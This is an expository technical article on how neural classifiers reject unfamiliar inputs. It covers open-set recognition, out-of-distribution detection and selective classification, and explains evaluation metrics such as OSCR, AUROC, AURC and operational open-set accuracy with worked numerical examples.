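# Rejecting unfamiliar inputs in neural classifiers: one-class and open-set recognition, and the trade-off between accuracy and rejection

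## What it means to reject an unfamiliar input, and why ordinary classifiers do not

A neural classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes, using numerical weights learned from labelled examples. If the training examples show ten kinds of animal, the classifier will assign a photograph of a teapot to one of the ten, because it has no other possible output. To reject unfamiliar inputs, a classifier needs one more possible answer, "unknown", and a rule for when to give it. The classes with labelled training examples are the *known classes*, and a test input that belongs to none of them is an *unknown*. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the examples of a food classifier to which users upload selfies and a self-driving car that should hand control to the driver when an object appears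 that was absent from its training data.

Almost any rule that rejects unfamiliar inputs also rejects some inputs from the known classes. It can reject many of them because of how a classifier arrives at its answer.

### From an input to a probability

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds offsets, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. The commonest is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others alone. The activations of the last hidden layer form the *feature vector* $f(x)$, the network's summary of the input $x$. From it the output layer computes one raw value per class, the *logit*:

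$$g_i(x) = w_i \cdot f(x) + b_i ,$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and the offset of class $i$. The *softmax* function then turns the $K$ logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{g_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{g_j(x)}} .$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability, and people usually call that probability the classifier's confidence.

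Training adjusts all the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for one example with correct class $y$ is $-\log p_y(x)$. This loss is about 0.4 when the correct class has probability 0.67 and only 0.01 when it has probability 0.99, so training pushes the correct logit up relative to the others. The total loss includes only the training examples, so it does not directly constrain the probabilities in regions of input space that contain no examples.

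Kardan and Stanley (2016), in *Fitted Learning*, illustrate the consequence with two classes and a single measurement, weight. The training set holds two apples, of 0.2 and 0.25 kg, and two watermelons, of 5.25 and 7.3 kg. A typical classifier puts its border halfway between the heaviest apple and the lightest watermelon, at 2.75 kg, and labels everything above it a watermelon. It would give a 50 kg object the same label, although perhaps no watermelon is that heavy.

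Suppose the watermelon logit exceeds the apple logit by $2(x - 2.75)$, where $x$ is the weight in kilograms. The 5.25 kg watermelon from the training set then gets a confidence of 0.993, and the 50 kg object gets about $1 - 10^{-41}$. No confidence threshold can reject the 50 kg object and keep the real watermelons, because the object scores higher than they do.

The border separates apples from watermelons but doesn't show where the watermelons end. Kardan and Stanley call the resulting behaviour overgeneralization, and they found it in gaps inside the data as well as beyond its edges. They trained conventional networks on points from two concentric circles, one per class. The networks assigned the empty disc in the middle to the inner class and extended the outer class outwards without limit.

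### Ambiguity and novelty

A classifier may decline to answer for two different reasons, which are often confused. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, for inputs in a region where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and class, from *novelty rejection*, for inputs too unlike anything in the training set.

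If the example used pears instead of watermelons, a 0.2 kg fruit would be ambiguous, because plenty of apples and plenty of pears weigh that much. It would not be novel, since the training set might hold thousands like it. Collecting thousands more would not help, because weight alone cannot settle which fruit it is. Hendrickx and colleagues add that extra data also cannot remove the ambiguity caused by a model too simple for the true border, such as a straight line where the classes meet along a curve. The 50 kg object in the original example is entirely novel but, according to the classifier's probabilities, not ambiguous.

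An obvious rule is to reject an input whenever the largest softmax probability falls below some threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the apple-and-watermelon classifier above would reject fruit between roughly 1.65 and 3.85 kg and accept everything else, no matter how heavy. It rejects inputs for being close to the boundary between the classes, not for being far from the training data. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) describes such thresholding as rejecting uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes. Thresholding would catch all the unknowns if the classifier were uncertain about them, but Bendale and Boult found that this was true of only a small fraction. Thresholding still helped somewhat in their experiments, but it is designed for ambiguous inputs and is a weak way to detect unfamiliar ones.

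A classifier that can reject inputs computes a *familiarity score* for each input and rejects it when the score falls below a threshold. The largest softmax probability is one such score. How well the classifier rejects unfamiliar inputs depends mainly on whether the score measures closeness to the known data or only distance from a boundary between classes.

### Four related tasks

Researchers have split the problem into several tasks with overlapping names. The tasks differ in the kinds of data used for training and testing, and in the output required.

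| Task | Seen in training | Appears in testing | Output wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class recognition | One known class | That class and unknowns | Accept or reject |
| Open-set recognition | Several known classes | Those classes and unknowns | The right known class, or "unknown" |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Usually several known classes, sometimes with outside examples | Inputs like the training data and inputs from elsewhere | Accept or reject, without harm to classification |
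| Selective classification | Several known classes | The same classes | A class, or no answer where a mistake is likely |

Yang and colleagues show how MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, can be used for more than one of these tasks. In one-class recognition, the network trains on images of a single digit and must then tell it from the other nine. In open-set recognition, it might train on the first six digits and must then name those six correctly and reject the other four. The usual cross-entropy training doesn't work for one-class recognition because there is no second class to contrast with the first.

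Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection are harder to tell apart. Yang and colleagues argue that they mostly address the same problem and differ in their conventions. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes. Out-of-distribution researchers usually treat a whole dataset as known, such as CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), and test on a different one, such as SVHN (photographs of house numbers). This matters when interpreting results, because a house number differs from a photograph of a horse in many more ways than a 7 differs from a 1. Open-set researchers also discourage the use of extra training data, while many out-of-distribution methods rely on *known unknowns*, which are examples of no known class that teach the network to reject. Bendale and Boult accept that one can always train with such an "other" class, but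 point out that no training set can contain every possible unknown object.

Unlike the other settings, selective classification, also called classification with a reject option, assumes that every test input belongs to a known class and aims only to reduce mistakes. *Unified Classification and Rejection* (Cheng, Zhang and Liu, 2023) cites Chow's result that thresholding the largest probability is the right rule for this task if the probabilities are correct. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) objects to applying the rule to unknowns. A classifier with this kind of reject option still assigns an unlimited region to its known classes, and unknowns inside that region can receive confident labels.

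An input can be unfamiliar because its appearance has changed or because it belongs to a new class. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe a classifier trained on photographs of dogs on grass. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background looks different, but the classifier should still label it a dog. Such a change in appearance is a *covariate shift*. A fox may look more like the training dogs than the dog in the raincoat does, but it belongs to a new class, which makes it a *semantic shift*. Open-set recognition aims to reject semantic shifts. Yang and colleagues mention medical imaging as an exception, where it may be safest to reject any image that differs from the training data, whatever it shows.

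### Open space risk

The fruit example suggests that a good recogniser should claim little territory far from its data. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, turned this into a quantity. Let $f(x) = 1$ where a recogniser assigns the input $x$ to the class of interest, and $f(x) = 0$ elsewhere (this $f$ is a yes-or-no decision, not the feature vector). Let $O$ be the open space, the region far from the known data, and let $S_O$ be a large ball that contains both $O$ and the class's training examples. The *open space risk* is

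$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx} .$$

In words: of all the space that the recogniser labels as the class, what fraction lies far from any known example?

In the watermelon example, suppose weights from 4.25 to 8.3 kg count as near the data and the ball is the range from 0 to 100 kg. The rule "above 2.75 kg" accepts 97.25 kg of that range, of which only 4.05 kg is near the data, so its open space risk is about 0.96. If the range extends to 1,000 kg, the risk rises to 0.996. A rule that accepts only weights from 4 to 9 kg has a risk of 0.19 with either range.

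A recogniser could avoid the risk altogether by accepting nothing but the immediate neighbourhood of its training examples, and would then miss most new watermelons. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as a balance, the search for the function $f$ that minimises

$$R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f) ,$$

where $R_E$ is the empirical risk, a measure of the errors on the training data, and the constant $\lambda_r$ sets how heavily those errors count. Ordinary training minimises something like $R_E$ alone. The classifiers that Scheirer and colleagues had in mind were linear support vector machines, which place a flat border as far as possible from the examples on either side. Each class then receives a half-space, and nearly all of a half-space is open.

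This definition is more useful for thinking than for computing, because it does not specify how far is "far" or in which space to measure. Scheirer and colleagues present the formula as one possibility among several. It also measures volume, not likelihood, so a region where no input will ever fall counts as much as one full of plausible unknowns. This is a serious problem for images, because nearly every possible arrangement of pixels is noise. Bendale and Boult argue for measuring the risk in the network's feature space instead of in pixels, which makes the result depend on what the network has learned to represent.

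### Why the confidence is misplaced

Networks can give high confidence to strange inputs, which makes overgeneralization more damaging. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) drew wide attention to this problem in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, where they generated images by artificial evolution. They started from random images, altered them at random, and for each class kept whichever image got the highest confidence from a trained network. With a network trained on MNIST digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced images for every digit that looked like static to humans but that the network classified as that digit with at least 99.99 per cent confidence.

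A network for ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, took longer to fool. Evolving images pixel by pixel raised the median confidence across the classes to only 21.6 per cent after 20,000 rounds, though 45 classes passed 99 per cent. A second method, which favours regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes, brought the median to 88.1 per cent in 5,000 rounds. Some of these *fooling images* also fooled a second network with different starting weights, so the fault is not specific to one training run.

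Nguyen and colleagues favour the explanation from the fruit example, extended to many dimensions: the region a classifier assigns to a class can be far larger than the region its examples occupy, and an image in that region gets high confidence if it is far from every border. Their search proves that such images exist and are easy to find, but because it was designed to find them, it does not show how often an ordinary unfamiliar input would be one.

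Part of the trouble lies in the softmax. Because the probabilities of the known classes must sum to one, there is nowhere to put the probability that the input belongs to none of them, and Cheng and colleagues identify this as the fundamental flaw of the function in an open world. One can see what goes missing by adding the same number to every logit. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of −8, −9 and −10. If low logits all round were the network's sign that nothing fits, the softmax would erase it. (Other output layers keep the absolute level.)

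The requirement that the probabilities sum to one only partly explains why a classifier can be confident on an unfamiliar input, since ten probabilities of 0.1 also sum to one. Some class will have the highest probability, but its lead may be small. A full explanation also has to show why the logits would lie far apart on such inputs.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, supplied one, in the form of a theorem. A ReLU network cuts the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region $l$ its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $V^l x + a^l$. Each row of the matrix $V^l$ belongs to one class. Suppose that in no region does $V^l$ have two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ and every $\epsilon > 0$ there are a factor $\alpha > 0$ and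 a class $k$ such that

$$p_k(\alpha x) \geq 1 - \epsilon ,$$

and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, the confidence at $\alpha x$ tends to one.

The proof follows the ray from the origin through $x$. Each region is convex, so the ray cannot return to a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, every logit changes linearly with $\alpha$. Unless two classes tie for the largest slope, which happens only for a negligible set of directions, the gap between the logit with the largest slope and every other logit keeps growing, and the softmax probability of that class approaches one.

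For a one-dimensional example, suppose that beyond the last bend a network computes a logit of $2.9x + 5$ for watermelons and $3x$ for pumpkins, where $x$ is the weight in kilograms. At 10 kg the watermelon leads by 4 and gets a confidence of 0.98. At 50 kg the two classes tie. At 100 kg the pumpkin leads by 5, with a confidence of 0.993, and at 200 kg it leads by 15, with a confidence within a millionth of one. Confidence may thus dip and the answer may change along the ray, since the theorem describes only the limit.

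The condition on identical rows is mild. Two identical rows would mean that the logits of two classes rise and fall exactly in parallel throughout a region, which Hein and colleagues find hard to imagine in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling, a common adjustment that divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax, does not solve the problem. It makes each logit change more slowly, but the class whose logit grows fastest still receives nearly all the probability, only further from the data. The problem depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples, gives every class a probability of about $1/K$ far from the data, because all the bumps are close to zero there.

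The theorem does not strictly apply to real images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled indefinitely. To test how much scaling is needed, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9 per cent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Scaling by these factors generally takes the image outside the valid range, but when they forced the scaled images back into that range, the networks still classified at least 98.7 per cent of them with more than 95 per cent confidence on every dataset tested.

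Their results on less contrived inputs are less extreme. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.83 on unscaled noise. The unknowns score lower on average, so the softmax probability gives some information about familiarity. But the scores overlap so much that a threshold low enough to accept 95 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78 per cent of the house numbers. The MNIST network gave unscaled noise a mean confidence of only 0.46, and a threshold set the same way rejected practically all of it.

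The theorem and the fooling images have little bearing on unknowns that closely resemble a known class, and a better network does not reliably help with these. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, tested aircraft photographs with 50 known and 50 unknown types. Among the unknowns that got a confidence of at least 0.9, the classifier accepted 48 per cent with features from ResNet50, an older image network, and 87 per cent with features from DINOv2, a much stronger one. The comparison is not quite fair to DINOv2, since the ResNet50 classifier accepted and correctly named only 10 per cent of the known aircraft, against 50 per cent with DINOv2, and a classifier that accepts few inputs will also accept few unknowns.

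Their test on bird photographs, with 100 known and 100 unknown species, is more informative. The DINOv2 classifier accepted 16 per cent of all the unknown birds, and 44 per cent of the unknown birds to which it gave a confidence of at least 0.9. Because it accepted or rejected birds by that same confidence, these figures imply that more than a third of all the unknown birds received a confidence of 0.9 or higher.

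## Measuring accuracy and rejection together

The unfair comparison in the aircraft test is an example of a general problem. Measuring only rejection of unknowns or only accuracy on known classes is not enough to judge a classifier, because it can reject every unknown by rejecting every input, and it can classify as many known-class inputs correctly as it is able to by rejecting nothing. Researchers combine the two measurements in several ways, but each leaves something out, and two of them can rank the same pair of classifiers in opposite orders.

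### One test in counts

Suppose a test set holds $N_K = 1{,}000$ known-class inputs and $N_U = 1{,}000$ unknowns. At a low threshold, a classifier accepts $A_K = 900$ of the known-class inputs, classifies $C = 860$ of them correctly, and accepts $A_U = 300$ unknowns. At a high threshold, it accepts 700 known-class inputs, classifies 690 of them correctly, and accepts 80 unknowns.

| Rate | Formula | Low threshold | High threshold |
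|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of known-class inputs | $A_K / N_K$ | 90% | 70% |
| Correct classification rate | $C / N_K$ | 86% | 69% |
| False acceptance rate | $A_U / N_U$ | 30% | 8% |
| Correct rejection rate | $1 - A_U / N_U$ | 70% | 92% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | $C / (A_K + A_U)$ | 71.7% | 88.5% |
| Coverage | $(A_K + A_U) / (N_K + N_U)$ | 60% | 39% |
| Overall rejection rate | $1 -$ coverage | 40% | 61% |

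The high threshold rejects 220 more unknowns and 30 more known-class inputs that the classifier would have got wrong. It also rejects 170 more inputs that the classifier would have got right. Whether the high threshold is better depends on how much each kind of error harms the user, which no metric can determine.

The first four rates each use only one kind of input. The last three depend on the mix of known and unknown inputs. For example, if there were 100 unknowns instead of 1,000 and the classifier still accepted 30 per cent of them, the share of right answers at the low threshold would be 92.5 per cent instead of 71.7.

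### Different quantities under one name

Papers use "accuracy" for at least six quantities. To compute them all, suppose the classifier would classify 920 of the 1,000 known-class inputs correctly if it rejected nothing.

| What "accuracy" can mean | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Correct classification rate | 86% | 69% |
| Share of accepted known-class inputs with the right class | 95.6% | 98.6% |
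| Share of all accepted answers that are right | 71.7% | 88.5% |
| Share of accept-or-reject decisions that are right | 80% | 81% |
| Share of all inputs correctly classified or correctly rejected | 78% | 80.5% |

The last two are especially easy to confuse because both are called "open-set accuracy". *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) uses the name for the accuracy of the accept-or-reject decision alone, on a test set balanced between known and unknown actions. A known action that the classifier accepts but mislabels therefore counts as a success, although it counts as a failure in the operational open-set accuracy described at the end of this section.

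"Rejection rate" is also ambiguous. At the low threshold, the classifier in the example rejects 70 per cent of the unknowns and 10 per cent of the known-class inputs, which is 40 per cent of all inputs, and 87.5 per cent of its rejections are correct. If a paper reports a rejection rate of 70 per cent without stating the denominator, the classifier could be good or useless.

Some papers merge two accuracies into one number. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) uses the H-score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on known classes, $a_k$, and the accuracy on unknowns, $a_u$:

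$$H = \frac{2\, a_k\, a_u}{a_k + a_u} .$$

The harmonic mean penalises imbalance. Accuracies of 75 and 75 per cent give an H-score of 75, while 50 and 100 per cent, which have the same ordinary average, give 66.7. If $a_k$ is the correct classification rate and $a_u$ is the correct rejection rate, the example's H-score is 77.2 per cent at the low threshold and 78.9 at the high one. The H-score doesn't show which accuracy is lower, and it still depends on the choice of threshold.

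### The open-set classification rate curve

Evaluating a classifier at every threshold avoids having to choose one. Some earlier work did this by plotting accuracy against the confidence threshold, counting all unknowns as one extra class. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) found several faults in that plot. The accuracy depends on how many unknowns the test set contains, and a confidence of 0.9 may not mean the same thing for two classifiers. The curve also appeared to improve when Dhamija and colleagues squared all the probabilities from one set of networks, although squaring keeps the scores in the same order and so changes nothing of substance.

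They proposed the *open-set classification rate curve* instead, adapted from a curve used in face recognition. It plots the correct classification rate against the false acceptance rate as the threshold $\theta$ falls. For a familiarity score $S(x)$, a predicted class $\hat{y}(x)$ and a true class $y$,

$$\mathrm{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{|\{x \text{ known} : \hat{y}(x) = y,\ S(x) \geq \theta\}|}{N_K}, \qquad \mathrm{FAR}(\theta) = \frac{|\{x \text{ unknown} : S(x) \geq \theta\}|}{N_U} .$$

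The example gives two points on such a curve, at (8%, 69%) and (30%, 86%). The curve ends on the right at (100%, 92%), because the correct classification rate equals the closed-set accuracy when the threshold is low enough to accept every input. Squaring the scores does not change any of these points.

Many papers report only the area under the curve, often under the same abbreviation as the curve itself, OSCR. If straight lines join the points of the example, starting from the origin, the area is 0.82. It has a simple meaning. Put the threshold at the score of one unknown, and the correct classification rate is the share of known-class inputs that are both correctly classified and score higher than that unknown. Averaging over all the unknowns gives the area, so

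$$\text{area} = P\big(\hat{y}(x) = y \ \text{ and } \ S(x) > S(u)\big)$$

for a random known-class input $x$ and a random unknown $u$, ignoring ties. The area can never exceed the closed-set accuracy.

Its weakness is that it gives equal weight to every false acceptance rate from 0 to 100 per cent. In the example, three quarters of the area comes from false acceptance rates above 30 per cent, where few users would want to operate. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, report a case where this matters a great deal. They trained networks on four classes of CIFAR-10, tested them with ten unknown classes from a related dataset, and computed two scores from the same networks. One was the largest softmax probability. The other, called GHOST, divides the largest logit by a measure of how far the feature vector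 lies from those typical of the predicted class. GHOST had the larger area, 93.0 against 92.2 per cent, but at a false acceptance rate of 1 per cent its correct classification rate was only 28.1 per cent, against 63.8 per cent for the softmax probability.

Reading the curve at a few stated points is safer. Dhamija and colleagues did this for an ordinary softmax network trained on handwritten digits, with Devanagari characters as the unknowns. At a false acceptance rate of 10 per cent, the network classified 90 per cent of the digits correctly. That share fell to 8 per cent at a false acceptance rate of 1 per cent, and to zero at 0.1 per cent. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the unknowns, the same kind of network still classified 93 per cent of the digits correctly at a false acceptance rate of 1 per cent. The curve therefore describes how a classifier performs with a particular set of unknowns,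 and is little guide to the classifier alone.

The curve can be read only down to a certain false acceptance rate. A test with 4,500 unknowns cannot measure a rate of 0.01 per cent, because that would be less than half an input. Rounding can also limit the curve. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther point out in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* that some unknowns get a softmax probability that the computer stores as exactly 1. No threshold can then separate them from the most confident known-class inputs, so the curve stops before it reaches the low rates. In one of the ImageNet tests by van den Bergh and colleagues, no threshold gave a false acceptance rate of 0.1 per cent for an ordinary network scored by its largest softmax probability.

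The curve also averages over the known classes, so, as Palechor and colleagues note, one class could always be classified correctly and another never. Something close to this happened when van den Bergh and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, with letters that resemble 1 and 9 among the known unknowns. With one training method and its least favourable score, the correct classification rate was 58 per cent for the digit 1 and at least 97.7 per cent for the digits other than 1 and 9. Over all ten digits in equal numbers, the rate would still have been at least 93 per cent.

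A measure that depends only on the order of the scores is less suitable for monitoring training, which is supposed to change the probabilities themselves. For this, Palechor and colleagues propose a confidence metric that averages two parts. The first is the mean probability of the correct class over known-class inputs. The second is one minus the largest known-class probability, averaged over known unknowns, with a small correction so that equal probabilities score 1. Van den Bergh and colleagues used the metric to decide when to stop training, but dropped the second part for networks trained without known unknowns because it gave unreliable results.

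### AUROC, and how it can reverse a ranking

The commonest measure in the field, AUROC, is the area under a similar curve, with the acceptance rate of known-class inputs in place of the correct classification rate. It equals

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(S(x) > S(u)\big) ,$$

again for a random known-class input $x$ and a random unknown $u$, with ties counting half. A score with no information gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. The example, with straight lines between its points, has an AUROC of 0.87.

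Apart from ties, the AUROC formula is the same as the one for the open-set area, but without the condition $\hat{y}(x) = y$. The two areas therefore differ by the probability that a known-class input is misclassified but still scores higher than the unknown input. Such inputs raise AUROC, although accepting them produces wrong answers.

This is enough to reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose A and B each classify 80 per cent of known-class inputs correctly. A gives its misclassified inputs higher scores than any unknown, and its correctly classified inputs outscore a random unknown 90 per cent of the time. B gives its misclassified inputs lower scores than any unknown, and its correctly classified inputs outscore a random unknown 95 per cent of the time.

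| | AUROC | Area under the open-set curve |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.90 = 0.92$ | $0.8 \times 0.90 = 0.72$ |
| Classifier B | $0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.76$ | $0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.76$ |

A is far better when measured by AUROC, but B is somewhat better when measured by the open-set curve. Most users would also prefer B, because it tends to reject the inputs it would get wrong. B combines ambiguity rejection with novelty rejection, and AUROC penalizes ambiguity rejection.

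More often, rankings reverse because the closed-set accuracies differ. The P1 test, designed by Palechor and colleagues, uses 116 dog breeds as known classes and 166 non-animal classes as unknowns. Van den Bergh and colleagues used it to compare an ordinary network scored by GHOST with a network that had an additional output for known unknowns and was scored by its largest known-class probability. The ordinary network had the higher AUROC (99.1 against 97.9 per cent), but the other had the higher closed-set accuracy (78.4 against 77.4 per cent) and the larger open-set area (77.5 against 77.1 per cent). The 0.4-point difference in area is too small to prefer either network, although a reader who saw only the AUROC would have concluded that the ordinary one was better.

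In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) call AUROC flawed because it leaves out classification accuracy. That is a fair objection to using AUROC alone, but the measure still helps explain why a classifier does badly, because it isolates the familiarity score. Van den Bergh and colleagues report it beside closed-set accuracy for that reason, and find both easier to interpret than the combined measures. The objection doesn't apply to one-class recognition, because there is no second known class to confuse with the first. Every accepted known-class input is therefore classified correctly, and the two curves coincide.

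A related measure is the false acceptance rate at the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of known-class inputs, often abbreviated FPR95. The 78 per cent for house numbers in the experiment of Hein and colleagues was an FPR95. In the worked example, again with straight lines, it is 65 per cent. Like AUROC, FPR95 does not depend on whether the accepted inputs get the right class. It also depends heavily on the few known-class inputs with the lowest scores. If 6 per cent of the photographs are badly blurred, the threshold must be low enough to accept some of them, however well the score works on the rest.

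Bahavan and colleagues instead hold the other error fixed and report the correct classification rate at a false acceptance rate of 5 per cent. On the same straight lines, the rate for the example is 43 per cent. This is the share of known inputs that the classifier still accepts and labels correctly once the user has decided how many unknowns to tolerate.

### The F-measure and openness

The F-measure comes from information retrieval. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and in the simplest version for open-set recognition, precision is the share of accepted answers that are right and recall is the correct classification rate. In counts,

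$$F = \frac{2C}{(A_K + A_U) + N_K} .$$

In the example, the F-measure falls from 78.2 per cent at the low threshold to 77.5 at the high one, while the share of all inputs handled correctly rises from 78 to 80.5 per cent. The two measures move in opposite directions because the F-measure formula does not include correct rejections, so an unknown input affects the F-measure only if the classifier accepts it.

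Many papers instead use the macro-F1, which averages the F1 values of the individual classes. Palechor and colleagues object that researchers have given each class its own threshold, so the same input can count as a member of two known classes and as unknown. Researchers have also chosen these thresholds on the test data and reported only the best value. The average also treats "unknown" as one more class, although accepting an unknown may have quite different consequences from confusing two known classes. The area under a precision-recall curve can also be misleading. In data from an advertising competition, Dhamija and colleagues found two methods with equal areas, one of which could not reach a precision above 0.5 at any threshold.

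Scheirer and colleagues reported the F-measure together with the *openness* of the test, which describes how many classes the classifier has never seen:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{target classes} + \text{test classes}}} .$$

The target classes are the ones the classifier should recognise, usually the same as the training classes. A test with no unknown classes has an openness of 0. Training on six digits and testing on all ten gives an openness of $1 - \sqrt{12/16} = 0.13$, and adding 86 more unknown classes raises it to 0.66.

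Openness is useful for checking whether performance holds up as the number of unknown classes grows, but it measures difficulty poorly because it only counts classes. The P1 test by Palechor and colleagues has an openness of 0.24 for a network trained on the known classes alone. Their P3 test was designed to make rejection harder, with 151 known and 164 unknown classes drawn from the same broad families of animals, plants and objects, yet its openness is only 0.19. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that an ordinary softmax network's AUROC fell from 95.3 per cent on P1 to 86.4 per cent on P3.

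### Risk and coverage

Research on selective classification, where all test inputs belong to known classes, has its own vocabulary. Let $a_i = 1$ if the classifier accepts input $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\ell_i = 1$ if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, give the usual pair of definitions, which for a test set of $N$ inputs become

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} a_i , \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\, a_i}{\sum_i a_i} .$$

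In the example, the low threshold gives 90 per cent coverage of known-class inputs with a selective risk of 4.4 per cent (40 errors among 900 answers), and the high threshold gives 70 per cent coverage with a risk of 1.4 per cent. The *risk–coverage curve* plots risk against coverage. If the test set includes unknowns and each accepted unknown counts as an error, the risks become 28.3 and 11.5 per cent, but the curve then depends on the mix of known and unknown inputs. The error $\ell_i$ need not be 0 or 1. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) points out that plain accuracy is often a poor measure when some classes are much rarer than others, or when the task is to label every pixel, and recommends measures that allow other error functions.

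Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, compares the curve with the best one possible for the same classifier and calls the distance between them the *selective classification gap*. The best curve comes from a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. With such a score, a classifier with 92 per cent closed-set accuracy could answer 90 per cent of the inputs without error, so the example's gap at that coverage is 4.4 percentage points. Rabanser divides the gap into five sources of error and concludes that calibration, which makes confidence match the frequency of right answers, cannot by itself correct a score that ranks the inputs wrongly.

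The usual summary is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all coverages. Lower values are better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this average gives too much weight to a few confident mistakes. At low coverage, the selective risk is calculated over only a few accepted inputs, so one error near the top of the confidence ranking raises it sharply.

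Suppose a classifier answers 100 inputs, starting with the one it is most confident about. If only the first answer is wrong, the selective risk is 1 after one answer, 1/2 after two, 1/3 after three, and so on, and the average of these risks, the AURC, is 0.052. If the classifier instead makes seven mistakes, at ranks 50 to 56, the AURC is 0.046, which is a better score because lower values are better.

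Traub and colleagues accept selective risk as a measure at one fixed threshold, where it is the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. Their objection is to averaging it over thresholds. They replace it with the *generalized risk*, which divides the number of accepted errors by all $N$ inputs, not only by the accepted ones. The area under this new curve, AUGRC, is the rate of undetected errors averaged over all coverages. In the example with 100 inputs it is 0.010 for the single mistake and 0.034 for the seven. For errors that are all or nothing it has a closed form,

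$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_f)\, p\,(1 - p) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p)^2 ,$$

where $p$ is the accuracy without rejection and $\mathrm{AUROC}_f$ is the probability that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. The second term is what remains with a perfect score, and the first is the price of a bad ranking. Improving the accuracy or the ranking while keeping the other fixed always lowers the AUGRC. The AURC does not have this property.

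The defect shows up with real networks. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared a score from DeepGamblers, which trains a network with an option to abstain, with one from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random units switched off. DeepGamblers had better accuracy and better ranking, but its AURC was worse because it made a handful of its 446 errors with high confidence. For both methods, many of the confident errors were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so the AURC partly measured mistakes in the dataset. Across six datasets and 13 scores, replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

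The AUGRC still averages over thresholds that nobody would use, and Traub and colleagues suggest restricting it to a range of thresholds when the application has a relevant one. It is also usually computed only on inputs from known classes, so a classifier can have an excellent AUGRC while accepting every input from an unknown class.

### Accuracy at a threshold fixed beforehand

All the areas share one omission: a classifier in use has a single threshold, and somebody must choose it before the real unknowns arrive. *COSTARR* (2025) describes the case of an engineer who is about to deploy a system and wants to know its overall accuracy in advance. Cruz and colleagues proposed the *operational open-set accuracy* for this purpose in 2024, and *COSTARR* adopts it as its main measure. In the form that van den Bergh and colleagues use, it is

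$$\mathrm{OOSA} = \alpha\, \mathrm{CCR}(\theta^*) + (1 - \alpha)\big(1 - \mathrm{FAR}(\theta^*)\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{N_K}{N_K + N_U} .$$

$\theta^*$ is the threshold that maximises the same expression on a separate validation set. With this choice of $\alpha$, the result is the share of all test inputs that the classifier correctly classifies or correctly rejects.

A separate validation set is essential for choosing the threshold. In the worked example, the high threshold gives 80.5 per cent accuracy on the test set and the low one gives 78. Suppose the validation set has the same known classes and 1,000 easier unknowns, of which the low threshold accepts 50 and the high one 10. Validation accuracy is then 90.5 per cent with the low threshold and 84 per cent with the high one, so the engineer chooses the low threshold and gets 78 per cent in use. Reporting 80.5 per cent would be misleading,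 because the engineer could not have known that the high threshold was better without seeing the test unknowns.

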